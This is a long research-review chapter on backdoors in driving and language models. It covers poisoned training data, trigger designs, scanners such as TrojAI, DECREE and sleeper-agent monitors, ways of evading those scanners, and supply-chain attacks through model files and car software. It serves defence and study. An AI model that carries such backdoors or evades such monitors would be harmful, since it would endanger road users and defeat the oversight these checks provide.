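In *Temporal Logic-Based Multi-Vehicle Backdoor Attacks against Offline RL Agents*, Chen, Feng and colleagues (2025) ran closed-loop experiments with backdoors triggered by the movements of other cars. In their simplest attack, the victim car suddenly turned left when two cars passed it at the same time. An attacker could do this with two ordinary cars and leave nothing at the roadside for an investigator to find.

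The attacker in this study is a dishonest labelling company that poisons 10 percent of the training data, including the recorded driving actions. Chen and colleagues tested each model in 100 simulated drives. On the easiest roads, the backdoored model always reached its destination without the trigger and never with it. On the hardest roads, a clean model failed in 18 percent of drives, while the backdoored model failed in 33 percent without the trigger and in all of them with it. A more complicated trigger, in which one car braked while another overtook, was less reliable, causing failure in 56 percent of drives on the hardest roads.

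The training method also mattered. With behaviour cloning, which imitates recorded driving, the backdoored model failed in 31 percent of drives on the hardest roads with the trigger and 35 percent without it, although the trigger still pushed the car much further from a clean model's path. On the easiest roads, the trigger raised the failure rate from 33 to 90 percent.

At first, the backdoor also activated when only one car passed. Adding similar manoeuvres with correct driving to the training data cut failures on these manoeuvres from at least 78 percent to at most 13 percent. The same method would probably have made BadDreamer's backdoor ignore riders in blue. Testers therefore cannot rely on tests with objects similar to the trigger to reveal a backdoor.

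The main limitation is that the driving model received positions, speeds and distances from the simulator rather than camera images. Because it never had to recognise a car, the experiment shows what happens after a model detects the trigger, but not how reliably a real car would detect it.

A carmaker that trains a driving model in a licensed simulator can also be exposed to attack if that simulator is compromised. *Beware Untrusted Simulators* (2026) describes a driving model trained in a simulator that an attacker had manipulated. In a video of one test, the simulated car begins to stop for another vehicle at an intersection, but when the trigger appears, it continues and hits the other vehicle.

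An attacker can also control a camera-based driving model over a whole journey without a backdoor. In *Beyond Crash*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) mounted a screen on the back of a car in front of the victim's car. The screen showed patterns that made the victim's car steer in a chosen direction. The attacker's system switched patterns according to how the car responded, so the attack worked even though the car constantly replanned. In simulation, the car ended up at the attacker's destination on 34 of 39 routes, and the researchers also tested the method on a small physical car. Open weights would make the patterns easier to prepare, because the attacker develops them on a copy of the victim's model or on a similar one.

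### Where a car could correct the mistake

A backdoored camera detector might miss a rider wearing a certain yellow jacket. In a car whose driving software has separate stages, later stages could still detect the rider when they track objects over time, combine the cameras with other sensors or plan a path. An emergency brake working alongside these stages, if the car has one, could also detect the rider. Of these possibilities, researchers have mostly tested tracking.

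**Tracking** links the detections in successive frames and fills in short gaps. *Fooling Detection Alone is Not Enough* (Jia, Lu et al., 2019) describes a common setting in which the tracker keeps an object for 60 frames after its last detection, or two seconds at 30 frames a second. A car at 50 km/h covers about 28 metres in that time. An attack that only hides the object has to work on 60 consecutive frames before the tracker drops it. If the attack has a 90 percent chance of working on each frame, independently of the others, its chance of working on all 60 is less than 1 in 500.

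An attacker can mislead a tracker much more easily by shifting an object's detected position than by hiding the object. If the detector places a car slightly to one side of its true position, the tracker calculates that the car is moving in that direction and soon predicts a position outside the lane. In tests on 20 video clips, this attack needed two or three frames on average. When it lasted three frames, it succeeded nearly every time, while attacks that only hid the object succeeded at most 25 percent of the time.

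In *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023) tested adversarial stop signs from earlier research in a simulator, with a tracker, a planner and vehicle controls. The most effective sign had fooled its detector 71 percent of the time, but none of the signs made the car run a stop sign at 25, 30 or 35 mph, with ten runs at each speed.

The attacks were too weak at the distances where the car had to start braking. At 30 mph the car needed about 15 metres to stop, and between 15 and 20 metres from the sign, one attacked detector still found the sign in 90 percent of frames. The tracker therefore registered the sign while the car could still stop in time. The researchers then redesigned the attacks around these distances and raised the violation rate by about 70 percentage points. An attack's success rate against a single component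 can thus greatly overstate the danger to the car, unless the attack is designed with the rest of the car in mind.

Both tracking studies used adversarial patterns. Errors caused by a backdoor may be harder for a tracker to correct, because the same trigger is present in frame after frame and the detector's misses would probably not be independent. If the rider wears the jacket from the moment they come into view, the detector may never detect them, and the tracker would have no earlier detections to use. Neither study tested this case.

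**Other sensors** could reveal the rider, because a jacket that triggers a camera model would not affect a radar. This helps only if the radar data reach the planner without passing through the backdoored model. An end-to-end model may combine all its sensor data in one network, where a backdoor could override every sensor. None of these backdoor experiments included a separate sensor that could override the compromised model, and BadDreamer lists multi-sensor systems among its untested cases.

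VaVAM did not check for sudden disappearances, although a planner could flag them, since a rider in the middle of the road cannot vanish. It had learned to plan from the predicted future, and in most triggered clips it planned a path that would have been sensible if the rider had really gone.

An emergency brake with its own radar and simple, separate software might still stop the car because it would not depend on the backdoored model, though it would act late. None of these experiments included such a brake, so they cannot show how often a backdoor would cause a collision in a complete production car.

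An emergency brake also cannot help when the attacker wants the car to brake for no reason. Chen and colleagues trained their backdoor to cause this kind of braking too, and the simulated car failed to reach its destination in 53 to 100 percent of drives, depending on the road and the trigger. In *From Stealthy Data Fabrication to Unsafe Driving* (2026), the attacker sent false position data from a cooperating vehicle instead of using a backdoor. The errors were at most half a metre, but they carried through detection, tracking, prediction and cruise control, causing unnecessary braking on 9 of 12 simulated roads. The victim lost about half its speed within a second.

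## Experiments on finding, removing and containing backdoors

Fine-tuning, distillation and quantisation do not reliably remove a backdoor, so a carmaker may want to check a model for backdoors before installing it. Researchers have built scanners for this, as well as methods for repairing a model or monitoring it in use. They usually test a scanner on a mix of clean and deliberately backdoored models and count how many of each it flags.

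The largest series of such tests was TrojAI, a programme run by IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services. It began in 2020, and Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) published the results in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report*. The US standards agency NIST kept the test models on its own servers, and research teams submitted scanners without seeing those models. The main score eventually became AUC, the chance that a scanner rates a random backdoored model as more suspicious than a random clean one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect scanner scores 1.

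### Reconstructing the trigger

The most successful approach in TrojAI was *trigger inversion*, which works backwards from the model to a likely trigger. For a traffic-sign classifier, the scanner takes a few clean pictures, stamps the same random patch on each and chooses a class, such as "speed limit". It then adjusts the patch step by step until the model puts every picture in that class, while keeping the patch as small as possible. It repeats this for the other classes. A clean model usually requires a large patch, but a small one may be enough for a backdoored model because it has already learned to link a trigger to a class. The scanner flags the model if one class requires an unusually small patch.

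Object detectors take much longer to scan because the trigger patch could be anywhere in the image and affect any of many boxes. One TrojAI round allowed ten minutes per model, but several existing scanners needed 50 hours on average. The ODSCAN scanner cut this to a few hundred seconds by discarding unlikely classes and boxes early. Its average accuracy was 94 percent on 594 object detectors, 290 of them backdoored.

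ODSCAN assumes that the trigger is a patch that turns one kind of object into another. *Detecting Backdoors in Object Detection via Pre-NMS Prediction Distribution Shift* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 216 detectors with backdoors that affect a whole scene, for example by making every object disappear. ODSCAN caught none of the 216. *BEAGLE* (2023) had already warned that an inversion method that works on one attack may fail on another.

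Wang, Zhao and colleagues also built DistScan, which scans for backdoors without looking for a trigger. It counts how often a detector proposes each class on clean images, including most of the weak proposals that the detector would normally discard. It compares these counts with how common each class was in the training data, because planting a backdoor tends to distort the proportions. DistScan identified 204 of the 216 backdoored detectors and wrongly flagged one of 72 clean ones.

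These results somewhat overstate accuracy, because the researchers set the alarm thresholds to give the best accuracy on the same models. In a further test with 360 models and other attacks and designs, the average AUC was 0.87. A carmaker would also have to get the class counts from the supplier, which is a problem if it suspects the supplier of planting the backdoor.

### Scanning an encoder before its task is known

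An encoder has no output classes for a scanner to test. A buyer could instead scan a classifier built on the encoder, but the scan can miss the backdoor. In *Detecting Backdoors in Pre-trained Encoders*, Feng, Tao and colleagues (2023) trained three classifiers on one backdoored encoder. Two standard scanners flagged the classifier for house numbers, the attacker's target task, but not the classifiers for traffic signs and everyday objects.

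The DECREE scanner examines the encoder directly. It relies on the effect seen in BadEncoder, where pictures containing the trigger all produce nearly the same numbers. In one backdoored encoder, the outputs for random pictures had an average similarity of 0.24, where 1 means that two outputs point in the same direction. Adding the trigger raised this to 0.99. In a clean encoder, the same trigger raised it only from 0.22 to 0.29.

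DECREE works as follows:

1. It stamps a random patch on a batch of unlabelled pictures.
2. It runs them through the encoder and measures how similar the outputs are.
3. It adjusts the patch until the average similarity exceeds 0.99, while making the patch as small as it can.
4. It flags the encoder if the final patch amounts to less than a tenth of the largest possible input.

Feng and colleagues tested the backdoor detector DECREE on 444 encoders. It identified 330 of the 333 backdoored ones and wrongly flagged 2 of the 111 clean ones. Scanning a small encoder took 15 to 20 seconds. DECREE also worked with pictures from outside the encoder's training data, which is useful because suppliers often keep that data private.

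An attacker who knew how DECREE worked could evade it. Feng and colleagues trained an encoder to do so, which lowered the attack's success rate from 99.9 to 69.9 percent. That would still be high enough for someone who puts a trigger beside a busy road. DECREE can also miss triggers that are spread over the whole image. It would probably miss a backdoor like the one in BadDreamer, too. That backdoor removes one rider but leaves the rest of the scene unchanged, so the encoder's outputs for triggered pictures would not all be similar.

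A product can also contain a backdoor when its encoder is clean. A contractor can adapt CLIP, OpenAI's image-and-text model, to a new task by training a small prompt, and can hide a backdoor in that prompt. Jindal, Anand and colleagues (2026) built *CLIP-Inspector* to find such backdoors. It reconstructs triggers using 1,000 unrelated images, and it classified 47 of 50 models correctly.

### Recognising backdoored weights

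Some scanners examine only a model's weights, without running the model. Their developers train many clean and backdoored models of the same type and summarise each layer's weights with statistics such as the average, the spread and the largest value. They then train an ordinary classifier on these statistics to separate the two groups. The classifier can then assess a new model quickly.

This method worked very well on small models in TrojAI, with an AUC of 0.99 for one set of malware detectors. Its AUC for object detectors was 0.75. In the same round, a second weight-based method scored 0.52 and ODSCAN scored 0.93. Larger models give an attacker more weights to spread the changes across.

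A network's neurons can also be reordered without changing what it does, so weights in the same position in two separately trained models may not correspond. Sorting the weights by value before comparing them can help. For vision transformers that classify German traffic signs, sorting raised the AUC from 0.44 to 0.90, using a set of 250 labelled models.

A carmaker would struggle to produce enough example models to train a scanner for large encoders. Feng and colleagues cite 48 hours as the time needed to train one backdoored encoder. They also describe another scanner that learns from example models, though not necessarily from their weights, and needs 2,048 backdoored encoders and as many clean ones. Training the backdoored encoders one after another would take about 11 years.

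Reese and colleagues found backdoors much easier to detect when models had been fine-tuned from a single known parent model, because a scanner could subtract the parent's weights and examine just the changes. But if the parent already had the backdoor, the subtraction would remove the evidence.

TrojAI's scanners often adapted too closely to the models in a particular round, and some did well in one image-classification round but poorly in the next. The scanners were also very sensitive to details such as the learning rate and the number of training epochs, which a buyer often does not know.

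### Scanners for language and vision-language models

Trigger inversion is harder with text. Many language models have vocabularies of more than 32,000 tokens (words or parts of words), so there are over 10²² possible five-token triggers. In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) at Microsoft narrow the search by extracting poisoned training examples from the model.

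The scanner gives the model only the marker that normally comes before a user's message and lets it continue, using 510 sampling settings, then looks for strings that recur. It adds each of these candidates to the start of ordinary prompts. A real trigger tends to make the output more predictable and very different from usual, and the model gives the trigger little attention while processing the rest of the prompt.

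The scanner detected 36 of 41 models with backdoors that produced a fixed answer, and flagged none of 13 clean models, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). Zero false alarms in only 13 clean models is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 21 percent.

A scanner may not need the exact trigger. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that one token from a five-token trigger activated the backdoor about half the time in the smallest model they tested for this. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) also found that words other than the original trigger could produce the harmful response.

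Letting a model write freely is less likely to reveal a backdoor triggered by a subject than one triggered by a phrase. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a model whose backdoor responded to an obsession with Harry Potter. Only one of the 512 outputs it wrote freely had anything to do with the backdoor.

Several TrojAI scanners had a perfect AUC on language models with backdoors that worked more than 95 percent of the time. The evaluators then tried the four leading scanners on 12 models with less reliable backdoors, and the worst scanner did little better than guessing. This matters for cars because an attacker who can show a trigger to thousands of them does not need it to work every time. TrojAI also did little work on models with more than seven billion parameters, and Alpamayo 2 Super has 34 billion.

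*Assimilation Matters* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested a scanner on 3,600 backdoored and clean CLIP-type models. Its F1 score, which both missed backdoors and false alarms lower, was 89.9 percent. *HalluProbe* (2026) scans models that write text about images. It looks for unusual patterns in the words a model is prone to hallucinate, and it needs no knowledge of the trigger. Nobody seems to have tested any of these scanners on a model that plans a car's path.

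### Pruning and retraining

A buyer who finds or suspects a backdoor may try to repair the model. *Pruning* disables neurons that seem to support the backdoor, such as those that respond strongly to a reconstructed trigger. Some fine-tuning then restores lost accuracy. A more drastic method, *selective amnesia*, trains the model on random labels until it forgets both its task and the backdoor, then retrains it on the task with a small set of clean examples.

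TrojAI compared several defences on street-sign classifiers. The table gives results for pruning and for two methods that intervene while the model is running, without changing its weights.

| Defence | Attack success rate | Ordinary accuracy, backdoored models | Ordinary accuracy, clean models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pruning weights | 24% | 71% | 51% |
| Rejecting suspicious inputs | 20% | 84% | 91% |
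| Correcting the model's internal signals | 7% | 96% | 98% |

Pruning did the most damage to models without backdoors, so it is a poor precaution for a buyer who doesn't know whether a model has one. The other two methods use an extra network that compares the model's internal signals with those from 300 reference pictures. The developers trained this network on 288 classifiers, half of them backdoored, and showed it examples of triggered inputs. A carmaker would need a similar collection for its own type of model.

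Repair worked less well on language models. The best-scoring method still left an average attack success rate of 66 percent. Another reduced it to about 41 percent, but the models then scored 25 percent on a four-option multiple-choice test, the same as guessing. Reese and colleagues concluded that complete removal is still unsolved.

### Watching inputs and outputs

An attacker eventually has to show the trigger to the model, and a run-time monitor can try to catch it then. The monitor records what normal inputs or responses look like, compares each new one with them, and raises an alarm if the difference is too large.

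In TrojAI, the network that rejected street-sign pictures made the right decision 90 percent of the time with 300 reference pictures, and 81 percent with one. Both rates are far too low for a car camera. At 30 frames a second, even a monitor that wrongly rejected one frame in 1,000 would raise a false alarm about every 33 seconds. Waiting for several rejections in a row would reduce false alarms, but it would also delay the response to a real trigger.

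Object detectors are harder to monitor than classifiers because they report where objects are as well as what they are. *Test-Time Backdoor Detection for Object Detection Models* (2025) found that monitors designed for classifiers generally work poorly on object detectors.

A monitor for a voice assistant can be slower than one for a driving model. A short delay before an assistant unlocks a door is tolerable, whereas a car at 130 km/h travels 36 metres in a second. *Detecting Sleeper Agents in Large Language Models via Semantic Drift Analysis* (2025) describes a monitor that checks whether the meaning of an answer has drifted from normal and compares the model's answers to test questions with a baseline. The monitor was 92.5 percent accurate with no false alarms and took less than a second, but the researchers tested it on only one backdoored model.

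Monitors can also read a model's internal signals. *LLM Forensics* (2026) examined language models that switched from English to French or German when a prompt contained a trigger. Some internal features identified triggered prompts almost perfectly but did not control the switch. Disabling those features might therefore remove a way to detect the backdoor without removing the backdoor itself.

### What an alarm is worth

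Suppose that 1 model in 1,000 has a backdoor. This rate is only an illustration, since nobody knows the true one. A scanner catches 95 percent of backdoored models and wrongly flags 5 percent of clean ones. The table shows the average result for 1,000 models.

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoored | 0.95 | 0.05 | 1 |
| Clean | 49.95 | 949.05 | 999 |

The scanner flags about 51 models, and only about 1 in 54 of those has a backdoor. Scanning a million models in a public repository would produce nearly 50,000 false alarms to investigate.

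A carmaker that screens ten models a year would get one false alarm every two years. It could investigate each alarm for weeks or use another model, so it should make the scanner more sensitive than a repository would. If a lower threshold caught 99 percent of backdoors but flagged 30 percent of clean models, the carmaker would get about three false alarms a year and miss only a fifth as many backdoors.

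If a model passes the original scan, the chance that it has a backdoor falls from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 19,000, but only if the scanner catches 95 percent of the backdoors that attackers actually use. If the scanner cannot detect a type of backdoor, as with ODSCAN and the scene-wide attacks, a pass is almost no evidence that the model is free of it. The undetectability theorems show that a capable attacker can sometimes build such a backdoor deliberately.

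A second scanner can help. If the two scanners' errors were independent, rejecting every model that either one flagged would catch 99.75 percent of backdoors and wrongly reject 9.75 percent of clean models. But their errors probably overlap, partly because clean models can contain accidental shortcuts that resemble backdoors, which TrojAI calls "natural trojans". Wang, Zhang and colleagues found one in OpenAI's official CLIP model.

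A carmaker should investigate an alarm caused by a natural trojan even if it trusts the model's supplier. The alarm is false in that nobody planted the shortcut, but an attacker who discovers it may be able to use it like a planted trigger.

### Containing a model that may be backdoored

Since no scanner can rule out a backdoor, a carmaker also needs to limit what a bad model can do. Reese and colleagues recommend several layers of defence for AI in general, but the case for particular layers in cars is based mainly on engineering reasoning rather than experiments.

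Simple software between the model and the controls can cap how hard the car brakes, accelerates or steers. The cap is difficult to choose because one low enough to make false braking harmless would also make real emergency braking much less useful. At 50 km/h, a car that brakes at 8 m/s² stops in about 12 metres, while a cap of 3 m/s² would increase this to about 32 metres. One compromise is to let the model brake gently on its own and require confirmation from another channel for hard braking.

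Gentle commands can be dangerous too. A sideways acceleration of 0.5 m/s² moves a car one metre in two seconds, which may be enough to take it out of its lane. Limits on commands also don't help if the harmful command is to keep driving normally, as it was in the BadDreamer experiment where the rider vanished.

**Plausibility checks** compare the model's output with physical limits, a map and what the car detected a moment earlier. They can catch a sudden disappearance, like the one in BadDreamer, or a planned path that crosses a kerb. If the model never detected the rider, these checks need another source of information, as a tracker does.

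An independent perception channel can supply that information. It should detect obstacles with its own sensor and software, and it needs to be able to override the main model and brake.

A fallback determines what the car does when the channels disagree. A Level 2 car can warn the driver, but an empty robotaxi has to slow down and find somewhere safe to stop without using the suspect model. An attacker could exploit the fallback by displaying a pattern that makes the channels disagree, which might stop every robotaxi on a street. Stopping is usually less dangerous than hitting someone, unless the cars stop on a level crossing.

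### When two channels are not independent

If two channels each miss a pedestrian once in 1,000 encounters and their errors are independent, both miss the same pedestrian once in a million encounters. If there is also a small chance, q, that a common cause makes both fail, the combined rate is roughly q plus one in a million. With q at one in 100,000, joint failures are 11 times as common as they would be if all errors were independent. If both channels share a backdoor and the pedestrian is carrying the trigger, q may be close to 1, in which case the second channel adds almost no protection.

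The common cause may lie several suppliers back.

| Apparently separate channels | What they share | How both could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Detectors from two suppliers, fine-tuned from one encoder | Base model | Both inherit the encoder's backdoor |
| Two different designs trained on one public dataset | Training data | The same poisoned clips affect both |
| Camera and lidar detectors with labels from one labelling model | Labels | Both learn to ignore the same pedestrians |
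| Two small models distilled from one large one | Teacher | Both copy the same harmful behaviour |
| A planner and an emergency brake that use one list of objects | Input | An object missing from the list is invisible to both |

A backdoor in a shared encoder does not necessarily affect every model built on it. In the experiment by Feng and colleagues, the backdoor targeted the classifier for house numbers, and the other two classifiers built on the same encoder did not have the attacker's target class. But two pedestrian detectors do the same job, so a backdoor designed for one has a better chance of working on the other.

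Using different sensors helps, but models that share labels or a list of objects are still not fully independent. A radar braking system with hand-written rules would share no training history with a camera model, whereas a second neural network from another supplier might share much of it.

Comparing the two channels' mistakes on ordinary roads will not reveal a shared backdoor, because their errors can be unrelated without the trigger. The carmaker instead has to trace both channels' parent models, training data and label sources.

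## What has been observed in model repositories, driving software and cars

Outside the laboratory, people have uploaded model files that contain malware, attackers have compromised a tool that AI developers use, and security researchers have broken into cars through apps and entertainment systems. These cases all involve ordinary software. They show how an intruder might gain enough access to a driving model to change it, but not that anyone has done so.

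### Model files that run code

The best-known malicious model files use Python's pickle format. A pickle file is a list of instructions for rebuilding an object in memory, and some of these instructions make Python call a function. Model files normally use these calls to recreate parts of a network, but an attacker can use them to run any command on the computer when the file is loaded.

A safetensors file contains no instructions for the loader to run, so the loader only copies numbers into memory. But as Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues (2026) point out in *Lifecycle-Aware Dynamic Analysis for Secure ML Model Execution*, a buyer who downloads only weights still has to trust the code that defines the network and any custom layers and preprocessing.

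Formats that developers consider safe can have flaws too. A flaw made public in early 2025 let an attacker run code from a .keras file even in the safe mode of Keras, a machine-learning library. Hugging Face, the largest public model repository, added a scanning rule for it, but other scanners on the site still missed such files weeks later.

PyTorch, another widely used library, has a restricted loading mode that blocks most function calls in pickle files. Digregorio and colleagues tested it on 334 models. It rejected all 59 malicious models but also 117 of the 275 harmless ones, which gives developers a reason to switch it off.

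Some models also can't be loaded without running Python code written by their author, usually because the network has an unusual design. Siddiq, Romel and colleagues (2026) measured how common this is in *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting*, which covers five repositories. On Hugging Face, 1.74 percent of models included such code. On OpenMMLab, a small collection with many object detectors, all 16 entries did, although its maintainers review every contribution.

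Users of Hugging Face's software have to explicitly allow this code to run with a setting called "trust_remote_code". Many developers in online discussions wrongly thought that the setting only allowed the software to read a model's metadata. As of October 2025, Hugging Face was the only one of the five repositories with comprehensive automated scanning, and none fully isolated the code while it ran.

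### What repository scans have found

In February 2024, the software company JFrog reported about 100 malicious models on Hugging Face. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (Cesarano and Monperrus, 2026) describes them as able to run arbitrary code on any machine that loaded them. *Some Models Pose Security Risk* more cautiously reports that JFrog flagged around 100 "worrisome" models. News reports often call such files backdoored, usually meaning that the code gives an attacker remote access, not that the weights respond to a trigger.

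The heise online article *Hugging Face* describes two malicious models that Hugging Face's scanners had failed to mark as unsafe. The one that researchers examined looked like a test of a new way to evade detection rather than an attack.

More recent studies cover far more files. Digregorio and colleagues loaded PyTorch and Keras files from repositories updated in 2025 and recorded what each file did to the computer. *DITTO* (2026) collected Hugging Face's scan results for pickle files in recent, popular repositories. The Next Web (2026) reported the running total from Protect AI, a security company that scans Hugging Face's models.

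| Source | What it counted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Digregorio and colleagues | Files that attacked the computer when loaded | 23 of 77,974 (0.03%) |
| *DITTO* | Pickle files that Hugging Face's scanner labelled unsafe | 21 of 8,859 (0.24%) |
| The Next Web | Models with unsafe or suspicious features | 51,700 of over 4 million (about 1.3%) |
| Siddiq and colleagues | Hugging Face repositories with custom loading code | 36,697 of 2,107,935 (1.74%) |

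Only the first row counts confirmed attacks. Digregorio and colleagues checked all 23 files by hand and found that some ran system commands while others gave a remote attacker control of the computer. Their count is probably a little low because they left out about 10,800 files that needed extra software. They also only loaded each model, so they would have missed code that runs when a model makes its first prediction.

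The other rows mostly measure exposure. A suspicious feature may be harmless, and most custom loading code presumably does what its author says. Digregorio and colleagues found that 21 of the 80 supposedly malicious models in an earlier research collection could not harm a computer, and most of those 21 only printed a message. Siddiq and colleagues checked repositories with custom code against malware signatures. They found matches in 7 percent of those on Hugging Face, but more than four-fifths of the matches were for a 3D graphics file format.

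Confirmed malware seems rare, at roughly one file in 3,400, but pickle, the file format that makes it easy, remains common. *DITTO* found pickle files in 9.3 percent of the repositories it examined. Over about two years, *PickleBall* (2025) tracked repositories with at least 1,000 downloads a month and found that downloads of pickle models were still rising.

None of these scans tests how a model's weights make it behave. Digregorio and colleagues explicitly exclude attacks that change a model's predictions. Protect AI's database has a "backdoor" category, but it covers hidden changes to a network's architecture, such as the extra connection that responded to a checkerboard. These scans would probably pass a backdoored encoder from the BadEncoder experiments if someone uploaded it as a safetensors file.

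### Where flagged models end up

A malicious model file does no harm until someone loads it. Nguyen, Le and Babar (*Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, 2026) searched public code on GitHub for 16,977 models that Protect AI had flagged and found references to 3,757 of them (22.1 percent) in 5,040 projects. Some of the references were harmless, since the model referenced most often is a tiny one that Hugging Face provides for automated tests.

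Apart from such test models, the most widely used flagged model was a text classifier with more than 655,000 downloads. Developers had fine-tuned it into 24 other models but had switched only four of them to safetensors. A risky format can thus pass from a model to its fine-tuned versions because nobody converts the file.

For carmakers, the most relevant entry is YOLO11, an object detector from Ultralytics. Developers had fine-tuned 100 models directly from it, more than from any other flagged model. A scanner can flag a file merely for being able to run code, so the flag does not mean that YOLO11 is malicious. But a tier-2 supplier that wants a quick start on detecting pedestrians could easily begin with a model like this.

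Nguyen and colleagues also analysed how 1,156 Python files used the flagged models. None of the recurring patterns they found included a check on the model's provenance. Public GitHub projects may not resemble a carmaker's code, though, and a company could check a model before its programs load it.

*Malicious AI Models Undermine Software Supply-Chain Security* describes hypothetical scenarios in which malware in a model file alters a build server's settings, replaces a library with an insecure version or tampers with software updates. An intruder on a training server could also replace the weights of a driving model, turning a conventional attack into an attack through the model.

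### Three open driving stacks

Carmakers rarely publish their driving software, so researchers study open alternatives. In September 2025, Haque and colleagues scanned openpilot and two larger systems meant for Level 3 and 4 driving: Apollo, which the Chinese company Baidu released, and Autoware, which is popular in academic research.

The study used static analysis, which examines code without running it. Flawfinder checked the C and C++ code, and Bandit checked the Python code. Semgrep checked both and also looked for known vulnerabilities in third-party packages. A Microsoft tool listed each project's components, and a scanner called Grype compared the list with vulnerability databases.

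| | Apollo | openpilot | Autoware Core |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weaknesses Semgrep found in the code | 71 | 57 | 7 |
| Packages Semgrep scanned | 1,515 | 314 | 0 |
| Package problems Semgrep found | 91 | 1 | 0 |
| Package problems Grype found | 84 | 3 | 0 |

A quarter of Semgrep's 135 code findings were places where an attacker might inject an operating-system command. The next most common weakness could let an attacker reach files outside the intended folder. Nine findings, all in openpilot, were about unsafe loading of saved data, the same kind of weakness that makes pickle dangerous. In C and C++ code, Flawfinder also reported many possible buffer overflows, where a program writes past the end of its allocated memory.

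Apollo looks much worse than the others, partly because it has more packages to check. The critical vulnerabilities that Haque and colleagues name are in JavaScript packages such as ejs and loader-utils, which developers normally use for web pages and build tools rather than for steering. Autoware Core's clean package result means very little because Semgrep found no packages to scan.

The Bandit results are even harder to interpret. The chapter reports 1,179 vulnerable Python files in openpilot but says Bandit analysed only 481, so the larger number presumably counts warnings, not files. Most of the warnings concern how the code handles errors. When Siddiq and colleagues ran Bandit on model repositories, most warnings of this type came from a low-severity rule about assert statements, which programmers use to check their assumptions. Many of openpilot's warnings are probably similar.

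Static analysis cannot assess a model's weights. It looks for risky patterns in code, such as an unchecked input that reaches a system command. The code that runs a neural network multiplies and adds whatever numbers are in the weights file. If someone replaced openpilot's driving model with a backdoored one of the same design, the source code would not change, and these tools would produce the same reports.

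### Dependencies and development tools

Carmakers depend on the many programs used to train and serve a model, as well as the software in the car. To estimate how many there are, Cesarano and Monperrus chose 48 open-source projects that together cover everything from data collection to running the finished model, and traced the packages each one needs. The projects directly require 4,664 packages. Including the packages that those packages need, the total is 11,508, with about 392 million lines of code.

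For every line of their own code, the 48 projects include almost four more through dependencies that the developer did not choose. The ratio may be higher, because the researchers did not trace indirect dependencies for C and C++ code. Together, the projects form a plausible general AI system, but no carmaker is known to use it.

Cesarano and Monperrus also explain why a well-established check for ordinary software fails for models. An outsider can often rebuild a program from its source code and compare the result with the published file, and any difference suggests tampering. Retraining a model produces different weights each time, even with the same data and hardware, because tiny rounding differences accumulate over millions of steps, so a mismatch with the published weights is not evidence of tampering.

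It is also hard to find out which models were trained on a dataset that turns out to contain harmful material. In December 2023, the Stanford Internet Observatory found more than 1,000 child sexual abuse images in LAION-5B, a public dataset of five billion captioned images. Its report recommended withdrawing models trained on the dataset where feasible, but no system tracked which models those were. A carmaker would have the same difficulty if someone found poisoned clips in a public driving dataset, since a supplier's supplier might have trained a model on it years earlier.

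In early 2026, attackers compromised LiteLLM, an open-source package that lets programs use language models from many providers through one interface. According to Cesarano and Monperrus, the attackers exploited a compromised dependency in the automated system that builds and publishes LiteLLM, then released a version that stole cloud credentials, keys for logging in to remote servers, and secrets from Kubernetes, a system that manages software on clusters of computers. Cesarano and Monperrus cite a report by the security company Wiz, which attributed the attack to a group called TeamPCP.

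The malicious version came from the project's real build system, so a signature check would not have exposed it. Signature checks have the same limitation when an employee at an encoder's developer is dishonest.

LiteLLM would normally run on a company's servers, not in a car, and Cesarano and Monperrus do not name a carmaker among the victims. The danger to a carmaker is indirect, because stolen cloud credentials might open the storage that holds its training video and model weights. An intruder who could write to that storage could poison the data or replace a model. The code that attackers added to LiteLLM stole secrets, but the account contains no sign that they used those secrets to alter anyone's model.

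### Weaknesses in connected cars

In 2015, security researchers remotely accessed a Jeep Cherokee's infotainment system and used it to interfere with the car's driving functions. Fiat Chrysler then recalled about 1.4 million vehicles in the US to fix the flaw.

Many of the weaknesses that researchers now report are outside the car. *Your Car's Biggest Security Weakness Could Be Somewhere Unexpected* (Öz, 2026) describes a University of Gothenburg and Chalmers University of Technology study of 413 automotive software vulnerabilities recorded between January 2022 and September 2024. External applications, such as phone apps and cloud services, accounted for 36.2 percent, followed by chips and embedded software at 23.5 percent.

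Many reported vulnerabilities are never used in attacks. Only 17 automotive vulnerabilities from the study period were in the US cybersecurity agency's catalogue of flaws that attackers have exploited. The lead researcher, Srijita Basu, told Öz that the findings cannot show what share of cars someone could hack.

Tests on real cars have had similar results. In *Towards Understanding and Characterizing Vulnerabilities in Intelligent Connected Vehicles through Real-World Exploits*, Wang, Ning and colleagues (2026) collected 649 confirmed vulnerabilities, 592 of them from eight hacking competitions in China. The competitions covered 48 vehicles from 19 manufacturers, including BMW, Tesla and Audi. Contestants worked without technical documents and then had to repeat each attack on a second car they had no legitimate access to.

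Cloud platforms accounted for 37.8 percent of the vulnerabilities and infotainment systems for 32.0 percent. The most common problem was poor access control, including 75 weak passwords. Two vulnerabilities let an attacker forge a software upgrade, and another 23 allowed the installation of arbitrary software. These vulnerabilities are the closest to an attack on a model, because someone who can install software on the computer that runs the model might be able to replace it, though the study reports no attempt to do so.

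A cabin assistant may be easier to reach than a driving model because it usually runs on the infotainment system or in the cloud, where most of the vulnerabilities were found. To change a driving model, an intruder would normally also have to get from the infotainment system to the driver-assistance computer.

*Monitoring Vulnerabilities in Next-Generation Automotive Operating Systems* (2026) tested the first part of that route with two attacks, both of which worked. In one, the victim installed an app from the car's own app store, and hidden code in the app gave the attacker lasting access to the infotainment unit. In the other, the attacker used a known flaw to run code on the unit and collect personal data. Drawing on earlier research rather than its own tests, the study describes a likely next step in which the attacker crosses a vulnerable gateway and sends commands to the brakes or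 steering.

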